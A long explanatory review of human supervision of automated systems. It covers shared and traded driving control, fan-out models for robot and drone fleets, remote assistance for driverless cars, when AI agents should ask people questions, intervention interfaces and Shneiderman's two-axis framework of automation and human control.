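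People also used fewer commands than the catalogue offered. Many just said "right", whether they wanted the car to turn or change lanes. Detjen and colleagues suggest that five commands might be enough, because the car can use its position to determine which manoeuvre makes sense. That would shift a little more of the decision to the machine.

### Sharing control and trading it

In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, a driver and a car share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they take turns. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) grew out of ten years of classroom debates over which is better for cars. The debate concentrates on haptic shared control, in which a motor applies gentle forces to the steering wheel or a pedal. Drivers feel where the automation is guiding the car and can follow or push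 against it without switching it off. With traded control, the automation drives until someone takes over.

David Abbink argues for sharing control as long as drivers remain responsible for catching errors. His most striking evidence is a simulator study by Flemisch and others, in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed it over left the road. Joost de Winter replies that the test exaggerates the benefit of sharing because automation rarely fails completely at the worst possible moment.

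In ordinary driving the benefit is small. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road were on average 8.7 centimetres from the centre of the lane when steering by hand and 7.4 centimetres with shared control. They also drove faster with shared control, at 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7, so they may have traded some of the added safety for speed. De Winter also quotes two car-following studies in which the gap to the car ahead varied slightly more with the haptic pedal than without it.

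De Winter's own strongest figures come from an emergency in which the car had to steer around a pedestrian. Assuming that the automation works in 99 per cent of emergencies and steers into oncoming traffic in the rest, he expects 10 collisions per 1,000 emergencies if the automation has sole control, 55 if it guides the wheel strongly and 228 if it guides it weakly. The 10 are the cases in which the automation fails, which the driver could not correct because the wheel was disconnected. This is a good argument for letting a car take over from a person in the last second before a crash, but it does not help someone who has to take over from the car after watching it for an hour.

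Bastiaan Petermeijer, who moderates the debate, describes a test-track study that used the same automation with traded and shared control. The car followed a path uncomfortably close to a parked car. Drivers with traded control took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers with shared control could steer further out and keep it on, though they had to push against the wheel. They still preferred sharing. Petermeijer thinks trading suits simple roads, where the car can give plenty of warning, and sharing suits moderately complex ones, where the driver may have to correct the car at any moment. That seems reasonable, but de Winter and colleagues present the accompanying curves as a hypothesis, and few studies have compared the two directly.

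Shared control keeps drivers physically active, and Abbink expects this to keep them mentally engaged too. Petermeijer finds this plausible but sees little evidence for it, because a driver could keep both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

### Feeling what the automation is doing

Someone might also feel the automation's commands without sharing control. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tested this with ten people in *Embodied Supervision*. An operator used a joystick to make a cursor follow one of three moving targets, occasionally switching between them. The participants acted as supervisors and had to say which target the operator was following. In one condition they saw only the screen, in another they also saw a joystick moving with the operator's, and in the third they watched the screen with a hand resting on that joystick.

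The joystick set the cursor's speed, not its position, so when the operator changed direction, the hand on the joystick could feel it before the cursor had moved far. In a simulation, target estimates that used the joystick signal had about 30 per cent less error than those based on the cursor alone.

| Condition | Time on the right answer | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 86.6% | 0.61 s |
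| Joystick visible | 84.7% | 0.56 s |
| Hand on joystick | 88.3% | 0.49 s |

The only statistically significant difference was in accuracy, between feeling the joystick and seeing it. It amounts to about three seconds of a 90-second trial. Feeling the joystick was not reliably better than having no joystick signal. Participants had also practised with a hand on the joystick but not with the visible one. A person stood in for the automation, so that person's delays and mistakes affected the results.

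The small advantage over sight is still interesting because Norman called for unobtrusive feedback. Some of Gilbert's participants said the visible joystick distracted them or they ignored it, so a moving control under the hand may be closer to what Norman wanted. But it only helps a supervisor who keeps a hand on it, and she can do that with one machine or perhaps two.

### How busy the drivers were

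Commanding manoeuvres takes very little time. Suppose a driver overtakes ten times in an hour on the motorway and gives three commands each time. At the average speed Detjen and colleagues measured for voice commands, her 30 commands take 26 seconds, less than 1 per cent of the hour. Whether she is busy for the rest of the hour depends on whether she has to watch the road, which depends on how far people can trust the car.

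The purpose of the commands changed accordingly. Detjen and colleagues explain that Winner and Hakuli's approach was mainly meant to keep drivers involved in cars that needed supervision. Their own version is for cars that do not need supervision, where a passenger might want to overtake a lorry that blocks the view. Such commands allow higher-level interaction without making it frequent, much like the interventions Schmidt and Herrmann had in mind for autonomous cars.

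Haptic shared control is the design that kept interaction intensive, because the driver's hands never leave the wheel. But the driver is still steering, with the machine taking over part of the effort, so the work has not moved up to manoeuvres or plans. The work may not be lighter either. De Winter cites a study in which drivers had a higher workload with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which applies forces to the steering wheel, than when driving by hand. He attributes this partly to the status lights they had to check and the warnings to keep their hands on the wheel.

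Neither of the two studies of gesture and voice commands reports workload ratings, so they cannot show whether commanding manoeuvres is easier than driving. The clearest gain was in how people felt about the car. Detjen and colleagues cite earlier work in which users found an automated car more attractive and less boring when they could intervene, and were more satisfied because they felt competent and independent. A few commands an hour may be enough to produce these benefits.

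## 2003–2026: How many machines one person can supervise

A driver who only commands manoeuvres has most of her time free, and her employer may want to fill it. In robotics, one way to use the time that autonomy frees has been to give the person more machines. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) already described this as a current trend in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*.

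Suppose a warehouse robot needs 30 seconds of help every two minutes. Four such robots take up all of a worker's time. Engineers then improve the robots so that each needs 30 seconds of help only every ten minutes, and the four robots now take up a fifth of her time. If the warehouse responds by giving her 20 robots, she is as busy as before and still gets a request every 30 seconds. The automation has reduced her work per robot but not her total work. She stays this busy only if the warehouse has enough work for 20 robots. If it has work for only four, most of her job disappears.

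### Neglect time and fan-out

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed a way to calculate how many robots one person can handle. Its example is a robot that travels in whatever direction the user gives it until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. A robot's neglect time (NT) is how long it works acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back to acceptable work. Olsen and Goodrich call interaction time "interaction effort" because most of it usually goes into thinking rather than operating the controls.

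One cycle of neglect and interaction lasts NT + IT and takes up IT of the person's time, so each robot claims a share of IT / (NT + IT). Fan-out (FO), the estimated number of robots one person can supervise at once, is the number of such shares that fit into all of her time:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

A robot that works alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention takes up a tenth of an operator's time, so its fan-out, the number of such robots one person can supervise, is 10. While the operator helps one robot, the other nine keep working.

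A person supervising as many robots as the fan-out allows is, by definition, busy all the time. If engineers double the neglect time to 180 seconds, ten robots take up only 53 per cent of her time, but the fan-out rises to 19. With 19 robots, she again handles one request every ten seconds.

A longer neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot can go unattended for longer because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it gets less done. They also imagine a robot that reasons from a description of its world in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but someone has to write the description. If it worked for 30 minutes on instructions that took ten minutes to write, its fan-out would be 4, well below that of the simpler robot.

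The task also limits how many robots are useful. A third robot adds nothing to a search with only two targets, and robots that all start in one corner get in each other's way.

Interaction time is the hardest part of the formula to measure, because nobody can see when a person starts thinking about a particular robot. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out instead, by adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. Researchers can then use the formula to calculate interaction time. Olsen and Wood also calculate the effort of interaction from measured fan-out in *Fan-out*. If the robots have a neglect time of 90 seconds and performance levels off at seven robots, the interaction time is 90 / (7 − 1), or 15 seconds. If the log records only ten seconds of input per request, the person spent the other five working out what the robot was doing and what it needed.

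Neglect time also depends partly on the person. Users in Olsen and Goodrich's experiments often stepped in before the robot had detected a problem, such as when they saw it heading into a dead end. People who distrust a robot intervene sooner. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025) criticises the older models for not separating the robot's ability from the person's behaviour, and finds those models' predictions too optimistic.

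### Waiting for attention

The formula assumes that someone attends to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption. A machine may wait because the supervisor is dealing with another one, or because she has not noticed that it needs her. It also waits while she decides what to do about it, but they count that as part of the interaction time. With waiting time (WT) as the sum of the delays from queues and from failing to notice, their formula is

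FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each request waits 20 seconds in the earlier example, fan-out falls from 10 to 90 / (10 + 20) + 1, which is 4.

A fall that large is realistic. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, one operator supervised four military drones. The drones flew planned routes to their targets, while the operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened and sometimes had to arm and fire the weapons. Including the waiting times lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67 per cent, mainly because of lost situation awareness. Even with highly automated drones that needed the operator only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36 per cent.

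However, the revised formula treats waiting as if it used up the operator's time. In the example, a full cycle now lasts 120 seconds, and four robots need only 40 seconds of her attention per cycle. She could respond to ten robots in 100 of every 120 seconds, if it did not matter that each robot stood idle for 20 seconds. The lower number makes sense where waiting is dangerous, and Cummings and Mitchell mention underwater vehicles that have to surface to communicate. They present their result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone can control.

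So a supervisor may already have as many machines as is safe and still be busy for only a third of the time. Giving her more to do would not necessarily make her notice problems sooner, since people can lose track of a situation when overloaded as well as when bored. More automation does not help either if it makes her slower to notice problems. Doubling the neglect time to 180 seconds leaves fan-out at 4 if the average wait grows from 20 seconds to 50.

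### Utilisation and simultaneous requests

Utilisation is the share of a supervisor's time spent attending to the machines. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance became significantly worse when utilisation exceeded 70 per cent. If each robot can be neglected for 90 seconds and then needs ten seconds of interaction, seven robots bring utilisation to 70 per cent. The fan-out of 10 is therefore too high for daily work, even if no robot ever has to wait.

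Utilisation can also be surprisingly low. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, trained a robot arm to do tasks such as fitting a disk over a rod. The arm alternated between doing the task and undoing it, so it usually reset the scene by itself. When a reset failed, the arm returned to its home position and an operator restored the scene. They measured how much help one robot needed and estimated the load from ten robots as

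utilisation = 10 × helping time / running time

The first three columns of figures in the table are theirs, and the last is a calculation from them.

| Task | Running time of one robot | Operator's help | Utilisation with ten robots | Requests that find the operator busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | 2,472 s | 21 s | 8.5% | 7% |
| Mouse | 1,909 s | 45 s | 23.6% | 19% |
| Test tube | 1,365 s | 42 s | 30.8% | 25% |
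| Brush | 1,030 s | 23 s | 22.3% | 18% |

Someone supervising ten robots that handle test tubes would be free for more than two-thirds of the time, but the robots would still often have to wait for help. Each robot needs help for about 3.1 per cent of the time. When one needs help, the chance that at least one of the other nine also needs it is 1 − 0.969⁹, or about a quarter. This assumes that the robots fail independently. If a change in the lighting disrupted all ten cameras at once, nine robots would have to wait, but the daily average would hardly change.

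Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their averages do not set an upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. They suggest staggering the robots' schedules and pausing only the robot that needs help, but they have not tested this with a fleet. Their estimate also leaves out the remote-control demonstrations a person gave before the robot started practising. The demonstrations took about 16 to 20 minutes per task, while the help afterwards took less than a minute. In Sheridan's terms, the operator's work was mostly teaching, with very little intervening.

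At a ceiling of 70 per cent, the same figures would allow one person to supervise 82 robots with disks or 22 with test tubes. The number of robots a person can supervise therefore depends heavily on the task, even when the robots are identical.

### Pilots with 5, 10 and 15 drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how fleet size affects the people supervising the fleet. Six experienced drone pilots wore headsets that showed a miniature three-dimensional model of a city centre, where simulated drones inspected five buildings. The pilots could let the drones fly automatically, change their routes or fly one by hand. Each pilot did a seven-minute mission with each fleet size, in varying order. The simulation froze three times per mission so that the pilots could answer questions about the situation, as in Endsley's experiments.

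| Average | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots lost track of the drones much more than of the mission, and most of that loss came as the number of drones rose from five to ten. The fall in points per drone is harder to interpret, because fifteen drones covered about 482 of the 532 points on the buildings, and some drones may have had nothing left to cover.

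The pilots also intervened by hand more often with five drones than with 15, when they relied more on the automation and reacted to alarms. One pilot described rerouting drones in the five-drone fleet to finish the smaller buildings first. With a large fleet, he said, his priority was keeping the drones safe, and he had little capacity left to improve the strategy. Another pilot repeatedly went through a mental checklist of coverage, alarms and batteries.

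These results come from six people using a simulator, but they suggest that supervising more machines can keep people busy with lower-level work. The pilots were busier with 15 drones, but much of the extra work was checking and reacting, and they had less time for higher-level decisions about the plan. One pilot avoided this by setting waypoints before the drones took off. Most of the professionals considered five drones realistic for real flights, and one said they would fly 15 only in a simulator.

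### Two people and twelve robots

Fan-out assumes that one person does everything a robot needs. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided the work between two people, who together supervised twelve real robots while the robots practised handling objects. A floor operator watched all twelve, decided when a robot needed a person and rearranged the objects between attempts. A teleoperator took over the robots that needed help from a remote control station, a job that required much more training than the floor operator's.

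With this division, the teleoperator spends no time walking around or resetting scenes, and neither person has to keep switching between kinds of work. Zhai and colleagues add that watching many robots at once makes it easier to spot mistakes the robots share. After several rounds of training, the robots succeeded in 80 to 95 per cent of attempts, depending on the task.

The ratio of six robots per person covers two very different jobs. The floor operator does high-level work, deciding which robot needs help and which situations the robots should practise. The teleoperator still steers one robot at a time. The floor operator can send her more takeovers than she has time for, so a larger fleet might need a second teleoperator long before it needed a second floor operator.

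Takeovers rescue the robot, and Zhai and colleagues also use recordings of them to train the next version, which is meant to need fewer interventions. Whether people then have less to do depends on whether the laboratory adds robots or moves on to harder tasks.

### A hundred robots

In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied a much larger fleet outside the laboratory. One person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold.

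Whether this counts as a success depends on what "supervise" requires. Judged by fan-out, it is a success if the robots keep working acceptably. But a job that repeatedly overloads the person is badly designed by the standard of workload, even if the mission goes well, because a fault might occur while the person is overloaded. The case is a strong example of high automation coexisting with intensive interaction. One person cannot steer 100 robots, so the robots must have done nearly all of the work themselves, yet the person was still too busy at times.

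One way to make such numbers possible is to command groups instead of individual robots, much as plays do. Researchers on swarms (large groups of robots that coordinate among themselves) aim for scale invariance, meaning that the operator's work does not grow with the number of robots. Grouping helps less with faults. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that operators often still need access to individual robots to diagnose what is wrong. If each of 100 robots needs ten seconds of individual attention every 1,000 seconds, the robots take up all of the operator's time.

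The number of machines a system can coordinate also doesn't show how many a person can supervise. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's software, which coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft while a person sets the constraints and can override it. This shows what the software can do, but learning what the person can supervise would require measuring how often she intervenes and how quickly she notices that she should.

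### When the size of the fleet changes

Robots break down, run out of power or join a mission late, so the number of robots a person supervises rarely stays the same for long. In two online studies, Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect workload. Participants watched seven-second clips in which drones of four colours flew across a map. One drone disappeared partway through, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

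In the first study, 16 people watched clips showing between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched clips showing between 8 and 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. Hunt and colleagues compared clips that followed a change with clips that had the same number of drones but followed no change. For instance, they could compare ten drones after twelve with ten after ten.

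After small decreases, people tended to rate their workload higher than when the number had not changed. After small increases, they tended to rate it the same or lower. Accuracy hardly depended on the direction of a small change. With changes of eight or more, the differences in rated workload shrank or disappeared, but people became less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease.

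Hunt and colleagues conclude that workload from a demanding period lingers, that people can ease into a larger swarm, and that a big enough change resets both effects. The ratings fit the first two conclusions, but they also fit a simpler explanation. People who have just rated their workload with twelve drones as 5 may give a rating close to 5 for ten drones, whatever they feel. The claim about big changes is weaker. The original hypothesis was that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline, but the ratings moved closer to it. Several participants described large jumps as stressful or disorienting, which supports the idea that such jumps are a shock, but not that they reset the earlier effects.

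The studies were small, and the published comparisons show standard errors but no significance tests. Hunt and colleagues also point out that software can do most of this monitoring, while real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems. The results still give reason to doubt staffing rules based only on the current number of machines. A supervisor whose fleet has just shrunk from 12 to 10 may need longer to recover than would be expected for 10 machines.

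### Driverless cars that ask for help

Remote assistance for driverless cars works like a robot that stops and waits, but with passengers on board. Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind a van blocking its lane. The car cannot determine whether the van is parked or waiting for a traffic light, so it stops and sends its camera images and a question to an assistant, who answers that the van is parked or suggests a path around it. The car then steers and brakes itself, and must still avoid anything that appears in its way.

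A slow answer therefore delays the trip, but it does not leave a moving car without a driver. This lets one assistant serve many cars. A remote driver has to attend to one car for the whole journey, so her fan-out is 1. An assistant also works at a higher level of control, because she chooses a manoeuvre or a short path instead of moving the wheel.

To judge a ratio of cars to assistants, one has to know how often the cars ask for help and how long each answer takes, including the time the assistant needs to understand a street she has not been watching. Suppose she has 40 cars, each of which asks for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. She would be busy for 20 minutes of every hour, a utilisation of 33 per cent. If each car asked every 15 minutes instead, she would have 80 minutes of work for every hour on duty.

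Companies can shorten waits without making assistants less busy by letting any assistant answer any car. If one assistant works alone and is busy a third of the time, a third of requests have to wait. If ten assistants share 400 such cars, each is still busy a third of the time, but a request waits only when all ten are occupied. With random arrivals and answers of varying length, the chance of that is about one in 400, according to the standard queueing formula (Erlang's).

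Assistants who share cars get a different one each time, so they don't know what the car has just been doing. Sharing also helps less when many cars run into the same problem. A parade that closes a main road could bring in dozens of questions within a minute, after an hour in which the assistants had little to do.

### Which question to answer first

Once several machines are waiting, somebody has to choose between them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this problem for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a person, such as the coding agents that some developers run side by side. Each agent in the model lacks one piece of information. It can search existing records for it, ask the person, or continue with work that does not depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

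Horvitz's rule for LookOut compared the value of asking with that of acting or waiting, for one program and one user. Here, each question to the person also delays the other questions. The goal in this model is to find the policy with the lowest total loss from delay, searching, interrupting the person and using her time to answer.

An agent that has already asked, and has nothing else to do while the person is away, should keep searching as long as

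q × (η + w / a) > c

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η the cost of an answer, w the cost of each period of delay, a the chance that the person is available in a given period, and c the cost of a search. The left side is the expected saving from a search, since a successful search makes the person's answer unnecessary and avoids an average wait of 1 / a periods. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, η and w are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1. The first search has a 30 per cent chance of success, so its expected saving is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9. Each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. After five failures, the next search has about a 2 per cent chance of success and an expected saving of 0.07, below the search cost of 0.1, so the agent should stop searching and wait.

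An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask a person for missing information sooner than an agent that is stuck. It can work while it waits for an answer, whereas searching for the information would take time away from that work. In one example, giving the agent one extra unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer a question from 50 to 75 per cent, and this is still the best policy. A more capable agent that can do more of the task without the missing information might therefore interrupt the person more often.

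The agents' questions also cannot have a fixed order of priority. Wang and colleagues describe an urgent task, A, whose answer is probably in the records, and a less urgent task, B, whose answer probably is not. If these are the only two tasks, the person should help with A first. If there is also a task C that only she can resolve, she should help with B first and let A's agent search the records, because that agent will probably find the answer and leave her free for C.

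Finding the best policy takes too much computation when there are many tasks, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation that calculates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07 per cent above the minimum. Its cost was also 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking. In these small cases, a policy in which each agent considered only its own task had a cost only about 1 per cent higher. With 48 tasks, the approximation's cost was 12 per cent lower than that policy's, because more questions competed for the same person.

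They also had language-model agents choose suppliers in groups of four purchases. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, coordinated agents asked 3.0 questions per group, compared with 4.0 when each agent considered only its own task. Their total cost was on average 11 per cent lower, though the saving varied widely between the ten groups. Coordination made no difference when the person was always available and searching was expensive.

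In these tests, a script that always gave the right answer stood in for the person. Real people have to remember or find out what each agent was doing, and they may get worse at this as questions accumulate. The model assigns the same penalty to every answer, so it cannot represent the loss of awareness that was the main cause of waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. Like Horvitz's rule, it also gives no value to keeping the person informed. A policy that avoids asking a question may leave the person knowing less about the task when the next question comes.

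## 2017–2026: Automation and human control as two separate scales

In Horvitz's rule and Wang and colleagues' model, software determines when a person should get involved. In 2017, Schmidt and Herrmann proposed the intervention user interface for the opposite case, where automation runs without requesting input and a person interrupts it because she wants something different. The interface unobtrusively shows what an automated process is doing, offers ways to change it and applies changes immediately.

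One of their examples is a light with a motion sensor. Someone configures once how dark it has to be for the light to turn on and how long it stays on, and from then on it works by itself. A person who wants to read under it can intervene by keeping it on longer that one time. If people do that every evening, the settings are probably wrong, and either the system adapts or somebody reconfigures it. Repeated interventions therefore improve the automation, so people have fewer reasons to intervene later.

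It can be hard to tell whether a person wants an exception or a permanent change. A commuter who sends her autonomous car down another road may want a different route only for today, or she may have changed jobs and need a new regular route. The controls can be ambiguous too. If she presses the accelerator and then lets go, she may want the car to slow down or to go back to choosing its own speed.

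### Truck brakes that stay off

Schmidt and Herrmann's most serious example is automatic braking in trucks, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it on again, and Schmidt and Herrmann write that this regularly causes motorway accidents. In *From Interaction to Intervention*, Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling write that drivers switch it off because of frequent false warnings. A car that joins the motorway just in front of a truck can also trigger unwanted braking.

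The driver has a reason to switch the brakes off for only a few seconds, but they stay off until she remembers to switch them back on. An intervention that ends by itself avoids this problem. Suppose she passes 20 slip roads in a nine-hour shift. If she switches the brakes off at the first one and forgets, she drives the rest of the shift without them. If she instead presses a button at each slip road that pauses the brakes for a minute, they are off for 20 minutes in total.

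Pressing the button 20 times a day would be a sign that the system needs reconfiguring. Herrmann and colleagues would make permanent deactivation impossible and could also make frequent pauses difficult. For some systems, they suggest requiring two people to start an intervention but only one to end it.

But a timer brings back the risk of mode errors. The brakes might return while another car is still cutting in, or the driver might believe they are back when they are not. Herrmann and colleagues therefore want the status of an intervention to be clear at all times. They also point out that interventions happen only in exceptional situations, so people cannot realistically practise them and may find them stressful and make mistakes.

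Schmidt and Herrmann based six design principles on Shneiderman's older rules for user interfaces:

- Automated behaviour should be predictable.
- The interface should make the options for intervening visible.
- Users should be able to explore interventions safely, for example with a preview of the result.
- Users should be able to reverse both what the automation did and what they did themselves.
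- The system should require little attention.
- The interface should show how person and machine currently share control.

The principle of requiring little attention conflicts with the two principles about showing options and shared control. Schmidt and Herrmann call this conflict the feedback dilemma. In the truck, a lamp that lights up only while the brakes are paused might satisfy all three principles. Their article uses examples to argue for the principles and reports no experiment on them.

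### Shneiderman's two axes

Schmidt and Herrmann wanted people to keep some control over systems that normally run by themselves. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) proposed a general framework with the goal of combining high automation with high human control. He put human control and computer automation on separate axes, which gives four quadrants. He objected to the idea that designers have to choose a point on a single line between the two.

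He also used the quadrants to compare four ways of giving pain medication to hospital patients. The table combines these with his everyday examples.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Playing the piano. The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock prevents overdoses. | Taking a picture with a phone. The patient squeezes a trigger, and the pump works out a suitable dose. |
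| Low human control | A mousetrap. A drip delivers a fixed amount. | An airbag. The pump chooses the doses itself, using sensors and the time of day. |

Shneiderman considers the top right quadrant often, but not always, the best goal. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, and people play the piano because they want to do it themselves. He also warns against excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic system that the manual did not mention and pilots had not learned to override. To show how designers can guard against excessive human control, he describes a lock that keeps pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing gear sensor shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

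In the pain pump example, "high control" can mean control over the medicine or control over the pain. With the simple trigger, the patient determines the size and frequency of the doses, although she typically has to wait six to ten minutes between them. With the more automated pump, she still asks for medicine but no longer determines the size of the dose, so she has lost some control over the medicine. She may have gained control over her pain, which is presumably what she cares about, if the pump sets doses better than she does.

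In either case, the framework has no axis for how much people interact. A lift passenger presses one button to call the lift and another to choose a floor, and Shneiderman counts this as appropriate human control over a highly automated machine. He wants computers to reduce people's workload, and he leaves open the problem of how people can stay vigilant "when user actions become less frequent". He evidently expects people to interact less often, so his framework doesn't show that they will be busy.

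### A phone camera, function by function

Shneiderman uses the phone camera to show that automation and human control can both be high at the same time. The example is more complicated when we separate what the phone does from what the photographer does.

| Function | What the phone does | What the photographer does |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | sets it | can change the brightness afterwards |
| Steadying | compensates for shaking hands | nothing |
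| Framing | shows a live preview | points the phone and zooms |
| Timing | waits for the button | presses the button |
| Focus | picks a point and focuses on it | can touch a different point |
| Flash | can decide whether to use it | can turn it on or off instead |

The phone sets the exposure and steadies the image almost entirely by itself, while the photographer frames the shot and chooses when to take it. The camera can therefore score high on both automation and human control, even though most of its functions are handled mainly by either the phone or the photographer. The four-stage model from 2000 already allowed for this.

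Focus is a better test of whether automation and human control can both be high for the same function. In Shneiderman's example, the phone focuses on a nearby bush instead of the person behind it. A photographer who knows about the feature touches the person on the screen, and the phone focuses there. Both have contributed a lot to one function, but they have again divided the work, since the photographer chose the point and the phone focused on it.

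The choice of the point cannot be divided like this, and here there is a limit. Suppose there are eight possible points, all equally likely, which makes three bits of uncertainty. Theil's coefficient can measure each side's share in the choice, as it did for the passenger with eight addresses. If the photographer's preference and the phone's are independent of each other, then

photographer's share + phone's share ≤ 1

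If her touch always overrides the phone's choice, her share is 1 and the phone's is 0. If the eight points form two rows of four, and the phone picks the row while she picks the column, the phone's share is one-third and hers is two-thirds. Either can gain influence over the choice only if the other loses some or some was unused.

The limit disappears if the phone always picks the point she would have touched. Both shares are then 1, even though she has done nothing to choose the focus. Her control consists of being able to overrule the phone if it ever chooses wrong. In this sense, high automation and high human control can coexist for the same function at the same moment.

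The ability to overrule a machine only helps a person who notices its mistakes in time. The photographer sees a preview before she presses the button, and can usually take another picture. The pilots at Strasbourg could have overruled their autopilot, but they did not notice the problem in time.

### Criticism of the framework

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2023) raised the psychological objection in *On Autonomy and Meaning in Human-Automation Interaction*. They read Shneiderman's framework as a form of supervisory control, in which people mostly monitor automation and occasionally step in. They argue that this does not guarantee reliability, because people are bad at monitoring. Their example is a driver who has a few seconds to look up, understand the traffic and take over from an automated car.

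This is a strong objection to some of Shneiderman's designs but irrelevant to others. Nobody has to monitor a thermostat or a lift. But he also proposes a hospital control centre for monitoring hundreds of pain pumps, and regional centres for managing thousands of cars. The people in those centres would face the same problems as Mackworth's subjects or Cummings and Mitchell's drone operator.

Sadeghian and Hassenzahl also argue that models like his give people control only by limiting what the automation may do. The phone camera is a counterexample, because it still focuses automatically when the user touches the screen to choose a subject. However, they are right about individual choices, because the phone cannot choose the focus point if the photographer always does so.

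Finally, they criticize the framework for neglecting what work means to people. They imagine an automatic typewriter that writes a text for an author to edit. She may control every word, but editing is a different activity from writing, and she may not feel responsible for the text. They also cite a study of adaptive cruise control in which drivers found the system supportive but driving less meaningful. Shneiderman does leave room for activities that people value for their own sake, such as playing the piano, but he puts them in the low-automation quadrant, which doesn't help an author whose employer has adopted the automatic typewriter.

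Shneiderman had anticipated part of this criticism. In 2020 he listed vigilance and the loss of skills as difficult questions, and he recommended clear feedback, locks against dangerous actions and records for tracing errors. HFES's *Book Review* (2022) reports that each part of his later book ends with a "skeptic's corner" on counterarguments. The reviewer describes Shneiderman's goal as the maximum automation that still allows the highest level of human supervisory control. Sadeghian and Hassenzahl read him similarly, but the reviewer approves of the goal.

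A more basic weakness is that there is no agreed way to place a system on the axes. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) puts a word processor with a spell checker in the quadrant with low automation and low control, but Shneiderman writes that spell checker designers take care to preserve the user's control. *Human-controllable AI* replaces "automation" with "autonomy" on one axis and describes the top right quadrant as a balance, which sounds more like the compromise Shneiderman was trying to get away from.

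Shneiderman called for objective measures of both automation and human control, tied to particular tasks. In another 2020 paper with the same main title, he expected others to challenge and refine his ideas and to validate them through research. Until someone measures the two axes, designers can use the framework as a reminder that high automation and high human control can be combined, but not as evidence that moving a system towards the top right makes it safer.

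### The case for a single scale

Shneiderman thinks Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels encouraged people to believe in a trade-off between automation and human control. He quotes Sheridan's 2000 remark that the levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected". Shneiderman sees the same mistake in the levels of driving automation from SAE, an engineers' association that sets vehicle standards.

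In his summary, a driver at SAE level 0 does everything, and at level 1 the car handles one function, such as steering or acceleration. At level 2 the driver can take her hands off the wheel and her foot off the pedal at the same time. At level 3 she can hand safety-critical functions to the car in certain conditions. A level 4 car performs all of those functions in certain areas and weather, and a level 5 car can drive anywhere a person could. The summary doesn't mention that a driver at level 2 still has to supervise, as participants did in Herzberger and colleagues' simulator.

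A single scale has an advantage for regulators, though. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels as an example of a scale that can anchor regulation and industry practice. An insurer or a court may need to know whether a driver was supposed to be watching the road, and they could not get that from a position on a two-axis chart. The SAE levels describe who drives, so they don't rule out human control over other things. A passenger in a level 4 car could still choose the destination or ask the car to overtake a lorry.

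The ARC framework adopts a newer scale for AI agents from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's role. They illustrate each level with the same agent, using the same tools to help someone study the economic impact of generative AI.

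| Level | User's role | Who plans the work | How the user can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator | the user | does the research and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | collaborator | both | edits the plan, does some tasks and can take over the agent's |
| 3 | consultant | the agent, with the user's advice | gives feedback, asks for changes and can pause the work |
| 4 | approver | the agent | supplies passwords and approves important actions |
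| 5 | observer | the agent | can read a log and switch the agent off |

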